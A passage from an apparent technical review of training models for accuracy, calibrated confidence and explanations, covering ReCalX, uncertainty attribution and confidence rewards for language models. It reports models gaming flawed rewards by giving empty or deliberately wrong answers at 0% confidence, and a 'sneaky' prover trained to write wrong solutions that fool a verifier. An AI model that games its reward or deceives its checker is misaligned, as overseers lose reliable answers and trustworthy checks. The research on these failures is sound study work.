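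A calibrated model's confidence could fall faster even if the heatmap stayed the same, as in the lesion example. The team checked for this by deleting random regions, and the curves were similar before and after calibration, so the heatmaps probably did improve. But Meaningful Perturbation, which gained the most, minimises the model's score plus two penalties on the mask, and the team did not tune the penalties. Calibration changes the size of the score relative to the penalties, so tuning them might have achieved some of the same gain.

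Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out how miscalibration distorts an explanation. They define the predictive power of a set of visible features S as the average cross-entropy with everything hidden minus the average cross-entropy with only S visible. They proved that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

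The baseline bias is zero if the model outputs the true class frequencies when everything is hidden. The information term measures how much the model's output reveals about the label when only S is visible. The calibration error measures how much miscalibration raises the cross-entropy.

Suppose benign and malignant lesions are equally common, and the tissue around the lesion lets a network label 60% of scans correctly. If the network is 60% confident in those labels, its cross-entropy is 0.67, compared with 0.69 when the whole scan is hidden, so the tissue has a predictive power of 0.02. If it is 98% confident, the cross-entropy is 1.58 and the predictive power is −0.88. The network predicts the same labels in both cases, but miscalibration makes slightly useful tissue look harmful.

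Their theorem about explanations of single predictions is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the actual attribution and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 · (largest calibration error) + √(8 · log(1/δ))

For 95% certainty, the bound's second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values are a common kind of attribution that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be revealed. For a probability, they lie between −1 and 1, so their squared differences cannot exceed 4 and the bound excludes no possible value. The case for calibrating single explanations therefore rests on the experiments.

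Decker and colleagues' correction, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each level of hiding, such as 0 to 10% of the features hidden or 10 to 20%. It needs about 200 validation examples, each altered ten times per level. ReCalX doesn't change the predicted label for any input, whether or not part of the input is hidden.

The order of importance can still change. Suppose a scan has three regions, A, B and C. The confidence is 0.90 with only A visible and 0.80 with only B visible. It is 0.90 with A and C visible and 0.97 with B and C visible. The Shapley value of A minus that of B is the average of the two gaps, (0.10 − 0.07)/2 = 0.015, so A ranks higher. If the network is overconfident with two regions hidden and needs a temperature of 3 there, the first two confidences become 0.68 and 0.61. The gap shrinks to 0.06, which is smaller than B's lead of 0.07 when C is visible, so B ranks higher.

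The team tested four image models on ImageNet, including a vision transformer. The table gives the transformer's largest calibration error across all levels of hiding.

| How pixels are hidden | No correction | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Blurred | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on whole images, worsened the transformer's calibration on altered images. It improved the other three image models' calibration on altered images, but much less than ReCalX did. An uncertainty loss that uses only whole inputs could have the same weakness, and measuring ECE on whole inputs would not reveal it.

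ReCalX also made explanations more stable. For the transformer with pixels replaced by zeros, the average change in a LIME explanation after a tiny change to the picture fell from 1.50 to 1.16. But stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a heatmap that is the same for every picture is perfectly stable. Better evidence of faithfulness comes from retraining models without the features an explanation ranks highest. On the Electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ranking from ReCalX and by 24% with the ranking from the uncorrected model. The team ran this test only on tables of data, with networks that were not transformers.

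Both studies calibrated models after training, so they do not test whether an uncertainty loss improves explanations during joint training. Scafarto and colleagues left that question for future work. The studies do show that better calibration can improve some explanations without reducing accuracy, which is a reason to expect the two goals to be compatible.

### Does explanation training improve calibration?

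An explanation loss could improve calibration by removing a shortcut, as supporters of joint training argue. Suppose a coloured marker predicts the diagnosis 95% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training scans, but only 50% of the time elsewhere, while the lesion itself allows 80% accuracy everywhere. A network that uses only the marker, with 95% confidence, has an ECE of zero at the first hospital and 0.45 at the others. A network that uses only the lesion, with 80% confidence, has an ECE of zero at every hospital. On scans from the first hospital, switching from the marker to the lesion would lower accuracy from 95% to 80% and leave calibration unchanged. Any test of this effect therefore needs data on which the shortcut fails. The benefit also depends on the loss changing which features the network uses, and the heatmap losses in the clothing experiment barely did that.

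Some explanation losses can make calibration worse. In the earlier UNIREX example, the comprehensiveness loss reached zero when the classifier's cross-entropy on the text without the highlighted words was 1.2, or a probability of 30% for the correct label. If the remaining words still identify the label 80% of the time, the calibrated confidence is 80%, so the loss trains the classifier to be wrong about a text it could classify. The object-removed loss for images has a similar problem if the background helps predict the label.

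In *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023) asked whether a prediction is more reliable when its explanation agrees with physicians' understanding. Their transformer used MRI scans and 18 clinical measurements to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. They trained it on data from 661 patients, and it was right for 60 of 100 test patients.

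Three physicians judged whether the attention map for each scan focused on the lymph node area. They also ranked the 18 measurements by relevance, and the team compared this ranking with the one implied by the model's attention. The attention map clearly focused on the lymph node area in only 18% of test patients, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11.

To estimate uncertainty, the team ran the model on 100 shifted or flipped versions of each scan and measured how much the prediction varied. A logistic regression fitted on 60 other patients converted this variance into an estimated chance of error. The estimate correlated at −0.30 with whether the prediction was correct. Adding the physicians' agreement scores changed the correlation to −0.28, so the scores did not help identify reliable predictions.

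The result supports Cresswell's warning that a convincing explanation can make a doubtful prediction look reliable. It is weaker evidence that agreement is unrelated to correctness, because with only 100 patients the data are compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.2. The model was also not very accurate, and few of its explanations were good. Most importantly for joint training, Kobayashi and colleagues did not train the attention to match the physicians' judgement. A network trained to attend to the lymph nodes might become better calibrated, or it might learn to produce the right attention map without using it to make predictions.

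### Explaining the uncertainty itself

An ordinary heatmap shows why a network assigned a label, but a doctor may also want to know why the prediction is uncertain. If a blurred edge causes the uncertainty, for example, a sharper scan might resolve it.

In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) used networks that output a mean and a variance, and applied standard explanation methods to the variance. They trained each network first on squared error and then on the Gaussian likelihood loss, a sequence that makes training more stable.

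One test used synthetic data with 75 inputs, of which 70 determined the average outcome and five determined the amount of noise. Explanations of the variance identified the five noise inputs, while explanations of the mean missed them. For individual cases, SHAP applied to the variance found 85% of the noise inputs when the noise pattern was simple and 70% when it was more complicated. CLUE, an older method that compares each case with a similar one that has lower uncertainty, found 7%, about the same as random guessing.

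Results on real data were less consistent. If an explanation of the variance is faithful, disturbing the three inputs it ranks highest should make the predicted variance a worse guide to the network's errors. This happened on a dataset with 13,750 cases but hardly at all on one with 1,599 wines. An explanation can also mislead when the variance itself is wrong. The Gaussian loss can raise the variance of cases that the network has not learned, so a heatmap might mark an unusual but clear feature as a source of noise.

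For uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, used the disagreement between members of an ensemble. If each member's attributions add up to its prediction, the variance of the prediction splits exactly:

Var(prediction) = Σ_i Var(e_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(e_i, e_j)

Here e_i is the attribution of input i, which differs between members. Suppose two members each predict 4. One attributes 3 to the lesion's edge and 1 to its shape, and the other attributes 1 to the edge and 3 to the shape. Each attribution has a variance of 1, and the two covariance terms are −1 each, so the prediction has no variance even though the attributions differ. Uncertainty about an explanation is therefore different from uncertainty about a prediction, and a calibration loss on the prediction alone would not reduce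 uncertainty about the explanation.

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat the explanation itself as uncertain. They sample several networks, compute a heatmap for each, and report the average heatmap along with measures of how much the heatmaps differ. They tested this with a small convolutional network on simulated voltage recordings with 15 kinds of disturbance. The location of each disturbance was known. In eight classes the disturbance fills almost the whole recording, so nearly any heatmap scores well. The table gives accuracy for all the recordings tested and other results for only the remaining seven classes.

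| Source of the sampled networks | Accuracy | Share of attribution on the disturbance | Overlap with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.7% | 0.173 | 0.257 |
| Five separately trained networks | 98.1% | 0.147 | 0.299 |
| Gaussian approximation around one network | 97.7% | 0.165 | 0.257 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.7% | 0.184 | 0.252 |

The overlap score compares the points in the disturbance with an equal number of top-ranked points, dividing the number of points in both sets by the number in either. Averaging over five networks improved this score but lowered the share of attribution on the disturbance. Dropout had the opposite effect. So whether accounting for uncertainty improved the explanation depends on the score, and neither score measures faithfulness. Faint noise in the recordings could also change the average heatmap almost completely. At the stronger of two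 noise levels, the correlation between the maps with and without noise was 0.11 for these seven classes.

The same difficulty affects explanations of uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight metrics to the method of Bley and colleagues, keeping only the variance terms and using small networks on the wine data and handwritten digits. Two kinds of metric were meant to test whether extra uncertainty in an input shows up in its attribution. One disturbs an input and checks whether its rank rises, and the other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation. The two kinds' scores were almost uncorrelated.

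On the wine data, the sampling version of SHAP had the best score for stability under small changes to the input. But when Schiller and colleagues ran it again on the same input, the new ranking of features had a correlation of about 0.01 with the old one. On the digits, inverting the colours of small patches usually lowered their rank as sources of uncertainty, when it should have raised it. Deletion tests were also unreliable, because hiding an uncertain feature creates an unfamiliar input, which can add uncertainty. The experiments used only 100 examples from each of five data splits, and Schiller and colleagues present them as an illustration. Still, a metric that fails on such simple networks would be a risky training target for a transformer.

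### Choosing a joint loss

For classifiers, these results favour an uncertainty loss that covers partly hidden inputs as well as whole ones. A simple choice is cross-entropy on both:

L = L_task − a · log p(correct class | visible part)

Training would average the second term over random masks. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, an ideally trained network would output the true probability of each class given the visible part of the image. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 would then mean that the hidden region contained that much evidence for the label. One loss would serve both goals, without the false targets of the comprehensiveness and object-removed losses. Accuracy may fall only slightly, as it did for Naouar and colleagues' transformer, which also trained on images with hidden patches.

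The masks should resemble those the explanation method will use, because the vision transformer's calibration error was seven times as large when masked regions were filled with zeros as when they were blurred. The masks also must not depend on the label, or the network could learn to infer the label from the mask's shape. Even then, a large network can become overconfident on masked training images, just as it does on whole ones. The developer should therefore compare the network trained on masked images with an ordinary classifier corrected by ReCalX, which removes most of the calibration error without changing any label. Applying the same correction to both networks before scoring their explanations would also keep a difference in confidence from being mistaken for a difference in faithfulness.

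For networks that predict quantities, it may be better to leave the variance out of the joint loss. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained the network to predict the mean first, then used held-out data to fit a variance model to its intermediate layers. The resulting uncertainty estimates were competitive with those from networks trained to predict both at once, and fitting the variance could not affect the mean predictions. A developer can still explain the variance afterwards, as Iversen and colleagues did. Adding a loss on that explanation would be premature while the metrics for judging it give conflicting results.

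## Language models trained to answer, state a confidence and give reasons

A generative language model can write a chain of reasoning, a final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a stated confidence such as "0.7" in a single text. The same weights produce every part, so the model needs no separate heads for the answer, the confidence and the explanation.

Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores finished texts. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several texts for the same question. Each text earns a reward r, which the program converts into an advantage:

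A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

Training makes a text's tokens more likely if the text's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 2 of 8 answers are right. The advantage is then 1.73 for the right texts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Every token in a text normally shares the same advantage, including the tokens that state the confidence. A developer can turn each of the three goals into a reward and apply it to the whole text or only to the part it concerns.

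### Why a reward for correctness favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if only right answers earn points, "I don't know" is never the best response. Even a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, which is better than the zero it would get for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers this way.

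Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores −1 on average, so the model should abstain, while one that is 95% likely to be right scores 0.5.

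Rescaling these points gives an equivalent scheme with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

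*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which expressing uncertainty earns as much reward as a right answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in a trivia test. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A model that always abstained would earn the full reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why this one still answered almost half the questions.

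A reward for correctness also does not train the model to state an accurate confidence, because the stated number has no effect on the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its own text. During training for correctness, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, although the model still got most of them wrong. The reward allows this kind of overconfidence but does not require it. Ma and colleagues argue that the best possible model under this reward puts all its probability on a single correct text, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct texts gets the same reward.

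### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model earns most by stating q = p. Its average reward is then

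p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward rises with p, the probability that its answer is right. It therefore gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives its best answer and honestly states its chance p of being right scores p + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.3 this is 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence scores 0, which beats an honest attempt whenever p is below about 65%.

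*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the reward 1 − 2(c − q)², which has no separate term for correctness, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns the maximum of 1. The table gives the average reward for an honest confidence under all three formulas.

| Chance of being right | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
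| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| SaySelf reward | 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Damani and colleagues proved a general condition: the reward for a right answer must be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every stated confidence p, where S(p, 1) is the penalty when the answer is right and S(p, 0) is the penalty when it is wrong. For the Brier penalty, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough.

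For the goals to be compatible at the optimum, the condition also requires the multiplier on the Brier penalty to be at most 1. If a developer doubles the penalty, an answer with an honest 30% confidence earns 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that low confidence was often appropriate. They also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. The table compares training for correctness alone with training on the combined reward.

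| Model and test | Accuracy: correctness only | Accuracy: combined reward | ECE: correctness only | ECE: combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| The same model, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| The same model, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
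| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Calibration improved greatly in every comparison. Accuracy on the type of question used in training fell each time, by at most 0.9 points. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy near 62% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these drops could be due to chance. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose after training on HotpotQA and fell after training on mathematics. The results therefore show a large gain in calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, but they don't show a reliable gain in accuracy.

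The model trained with the combined reward was only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability that ECE does not measure. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.24 that a model with the same accuracy would get by always stating 62%. The combined-reward model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on correctness alone.

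In another test, the team left the model trained for correctness unchanged and trained a second 7-billion-weight model to predict whether its answers were right. The second model could not affect the answers, and it reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, nearly as good as the combined reward. The main drawback is having to train and run two large models. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining improved calibration much less, with an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. It trains a model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above one half.

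Two further experiments tested the predicted conflicts. In the first, the team continued training the model already trained for correctness, now using only the Brier penalty. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its ECE was perfect and its accuracy was zero. When the team applied the penalty only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08.

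In the second, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, a strategy that was easy to find because the prompt explicitly allowed the invalid answer. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse, so training does not always reach the wrong optimum when a reward has one. Accuracy was 59.5% and the ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier penalty.

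Calibrated confidence can also improve accuracy after training. Damani and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. But on unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Conflict on hard questions

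Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with the same reward. To explain this, they proved that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and the texts in which it is more confident are also more often right. Training that favours right texts then also favours confident ones, which raises the average confidence when it is already too high.

The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, however, and so overlooks that higher accuracy also reduces overconfidence. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while average confidence rises from 90% to 92%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. For a penalty equal to the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, including this effect changes the inner product of the two gradients to

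2 · (confidence − accuracy) · Var(c) · (1 − d)

where Var(c) is the variance of correctness and d is the average confidence in right answers minus that in wrong ones. Since d cannot exceed 1, the inner product is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict in the proof therefore depends on leaving out part of the gradient.

The reward that Damani and colleagues used can cause a different conflict by weakening the incentive to answer correctly when the model states low confidence. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the incentive to be right is the difference, 2q. If the reward depended on correctness alone, the difference would always be 1. With this reward, it is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.4 at 20%. The incentive never becomes negative, but it can be weak on hard questions, where the model should state low confidence. Dividing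 by the group's standard deviation restores the incentive if every answer in the group states the same confidence, but not in general.

Ma and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, once with the combined reward and once with a reward for correctness alone, and asked both models to state a confidence. The model trained with the combined reward was 1.6 to 3 points more accurate on the three easier tests, but it scored 32.8% instead of 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 24.1% instead of 28.3% on the 2025 AIME. In programming, accuracy with the combined reward was 5.3 and 3 points lower on the two harder tests and 1.3 points lower on the easiest. The AIME results are uncertain because each year's competition has only 30 problems.

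To avoid the loss, Ma and colleagues rewarded the stated confidence separately from the reasoning and answer. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness. The advantage for the confidence tokens depends on how far the stated confidence is from a target, which combines the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group. The mathematics results in the table are averages over the five tests. LiveCodeBench is a hard programming test, and its figures are for version 5.

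| Reward | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 32.0% | 0.393 |
| Combined, on the whole text | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 26.7% | 0.231 |
| Separate, on each part | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 31.4% | 0.223 |

Separate rewards gave the best calibration on both kinds of task and prevented most or all of the accuracy loss. The gain in mathematics is smaller than it looks, because the model trained for correctness alone reached 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence. When Ma and colleagues kept their own confidence reward but stopped separating the two parts, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Since separation improved both accuracy and calibration, the combined version's worse results suggest a flaw in its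 training recipe rather than a real trade-off.

The separation is still incomplete, because both rewards change the same weights. The confidence reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, the target gives equal weight to its two parts, and the model cannot tell which answers are right. The target is 62.5% for the right answers and 12.5% for the wrong ones. The model minimizes the average gap by always stating 12.5%, the more common target, although the true chance of being right is 25%. Squaring the gap would fix this, because the best confidence would then be the average target, which is 25%.

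### Written reasons for doubt

In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence and explain it. They asked Mistral-7B each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions 100 times and grouped similar responses. They used the share of responses in a group with the right answer as the confidence the model should learn to state. GPT-4 then compared the groups and described, in the first person, what the model seemed unsure about. For example, if the question was when a building's town was founded, GPT-4 might note that the responses placed the building in different towns.

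They fine-tuned the model on the answers, reasons and confidences, then trained it with the reward described above. They also left parts out of the fine-tuning to measure what each contributed. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets.

| Fine-tuned to write | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.4% | 0.433 |
| Answer and confidence | 51.7% | 0.403 |
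| Answer, reasons for doubt and confidence | 58.4% | 0.341 |

This is weaker evidence that the three goals reinforce one another than it first appears. Accuracy on HotpotQA, the only dataset used in training, hardly changed (34.1%, 36.5% and 35.9%). The largest gain from adding reasons was on a set of true-or-false questions, where accuracy rose from 42.2% to 59.6%. Random guessing would score about 50% there, so the weaker versions may often have failed to give a clear answer. The reasons also came from GPT-4, a much stronger model, as did the word labels for the safety filter that Islam and Surdeanu trained.

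The confidence score is also flawed. Xu and colleagues call it ECE, but they average the gap between confidence and correctness for each answer separately instead of comparing groups of answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has an average gap of 0.42. If it always stated 100%, the gap would be 0.30, so a model can score better by being overconfident.

GPT-4 rated faithfulness from 1 to 10, based on how well the written reasons matched the disagreements among a model's sampled responses. The trained model scored 8.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 5.1 to 6.7 for other methods. This rating method resembles the way GPT-4 produced the training examples, so a high score is expected. The score also does not show that the reasons influenced the stated confidence.

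Damani and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. When their trained model skipped the analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while its accuracy barely changed (62.1% to 61.7%). Asking the model trained for correctness alone to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the confidence reward, although the analysis helped. Some of the rise in ECE when the trained model skipped the analysis may be due to the unfamiliar format.

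To test whether the analysis contained useful information, they also trained separate models to predict whether an answer was right from the full text with the stated confidence removed. Small models did better when the text included an analysis, but 7-billion-weight models did about equally well without one. The analysis seems to make signs of error easier to find, but a large enough model can find them in the solution itself.

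### Solutions that people can check

An explanation can also be useful because it lets someone check the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Legibility differs from faithfulness because a reader can verify a clear proof without knowing how its writer found it.

OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. Training for correctness alone made the solutions more accurate but harder to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the models' training went on.

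To keep the solutions legible, the team trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The team instructed a larger model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The team then trained a new verifier on data that also included the latest deceptive solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds.

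By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could at the start, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the solutions were still less accurate than those of a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Making answers easier to follow may reduce accuracy less than the experiment suggests. The helpful and sneaky provers shared the same weights, which may have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy at the end of each round. The team also required the model's working to serve as its explanation. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its working into a clear proof, perhaps with little or no loss of accuracy. Stopping the correctness training earlier might also have produced a model that was slightly less accurate but easier to follow.

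The result also depended on the verifier's size. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The experiment covered only one type of easy problem, so the accuracy lost by training for easy-to-follow solutions could be quite different on harder tasks. Rewarding how a model's reasoning looks can also make that reasoning less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

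### Explanations tested against the model's computations

Another option is to reward explanations for matching the results of experiments on the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer three kinds of question about a model's internal workings:

- what kind of text activates a particular internal feature;
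- how the output changes if someone replaces part of the model's internal signals with those from another text;
- how the answer changes if someone removes part of the input.

For the third kind, a multiple-choice question might include the line "Hint: B". The researchers run the model with and without the hint and record both answers. They then train a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Training penalises a plausible but false explanation, such as one that ignores the hint's influence, because it contradicts the experiment's results.

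In the main test, different models learned to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a reference description. The last column gives results from a harder test on complete internal signals, which the models had not seen in training. This test measures how well a description predicts where in a text the signal is strong.

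| Model that wrote the descriptions | Match with reference | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues found that a model explained its own workings better than a much larger model did, and they conclude that it has privileged access to them. But a closely related model explained them equally well, so the advantage may come from similar internal signals rather than from anything special about self-explanation. The team also found that explanations were better when the explaining model was more similar to the one it explained.

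This training does not show whether learning to explain conflicts with accuracy, because the original model stayed fixed while a copy learned to explain it. If one model were trained for both goals at once, each weight update could change which explanations are correct, so developers would have to keep repeating the experiments that produce the training examples.

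## Training on all three goals and the experiment that would show reinforcement

No published study appears to have switched an uncertainty loss and an explanation loss on and off independently in one transformer and scored accuracy, calibration and explanations each time, though several come close. Islam and Surdeanu trained their safety filter to label prompts and mark words, but their method uses uncertainty only to set the multipliers on the losses. Xu and colleagues trained a language model to give answers, reasons and confidences, but did not test a version that gave reasons without confidences. The two closest attempts are a text classifier from 2021 and a medical image classifier from 2026.

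### A text classifier trained on properties of its explanations

*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to label a text and select the sentences that justify the label. The paper used three datasets in which people had marked those sentences. The task in FEVER is to label a document as supporting or refuting a claim. In MultiRC, it is to label a proposed answer to a question about a text as right or wrong, and in Movies, to label a long film review as positive or negative.

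The network reads the claim and the document together. One head predicts the label, and another gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two outputs to get its final prediction, so the sentence scores influence the label. The basic version trains on two cross-entropy losses, one for the label and one for the sentences people marked. The team then added three more losses, each with a weight of 1.

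To compute the faithfulness loss, the team drew a random set of sentences, favouring those with high scores, and ran the network once on the chosen sentences and once on the rest. The reward rises when the chosen sentences alone lead to the original label, falls when the rest do, and includes a penalty if the share of chosen sentences differs from 50%. If, in a batch of eight texts, the chosen sentences preserve seven labels, the rest preserve five, and 60% of the sentences are chosen, the reward is 7 − 5 − 0.1 = 1.9. A random draw has no useful gradient, so the team used reinforcement learning for this loss.

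The consistency loss hides a few random words and penalises any change in the sentence scores. The confidence indication loss is meant to make the explanation reveal how confident the network is. It takes the highest, lowest and average sentence score and their standard deviation, and a small linear layer predicts the network's confidence from these four numbers:

L = |confidence in the label − confidence predicted from the sentence scores|

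This loss does not train calibration, because the formula never uses the correct label. Suppose the network answers 100 questions with 99% confidence and gets 70 right. If the linear layer outputs 99% every time, the loss is zero, but the ECE is 0.29. A perfectly calibrated network can also have a high loss, if its confidence cannot be predicted from its sentence scores. Atanasova and colleagues observed that the loss often "re-calibrates" the network, meaning that it brings the network's confidence and the linear layer's output closer together. They did not measure calibration error. In one of their examples, adding the loss changed the network's answer from a wrong "negative" to a correct "positive", with 99% confidence both times.

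The table gives label accuracy, then the F1 score for agreement with the sentences people marked. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Added loss | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% / 93.9 | 71.4% / 78.3 | 87.4% / 73.8 |
| Faithfulness | 89.6% / 93.3 | 71.3% / 78.6 | 89.1% / 74.9 |
| Consistency | 89.7% / 94.4 | 72.2% / 79.4 | 90.0% / 74.0 |
| Confidence indication | 87.9% / 93.8 | 71.1% / 78.1 | 89.9% / 74.3 |
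| All three | 89.6% / 94.3 | 71.2% / 79.6 | 89.9% / 74.4 |

The consistency loss improved both scores on all three datasets, as supporters of joint training would predict. But most of the gains are below one point. The largest, 2.6 points, is on Movies, which has only 200 test reviews, so the gain amounts to about five reviews.

An ordinary BERT classifier that selects no sentences is also a more demanding comparison. According to figures the team took from earlier work, it reached 90.2% on FEVER, 67.7% on MultiRC and 90.1% on Movies. On Movies, the added losses may only have recovered accuracy the network lost when it was trained to select sentences. On MultiRC, the basic version was already 3.7 points better than the ordinary classifier, perhaps because the human marks helped it find the answer.

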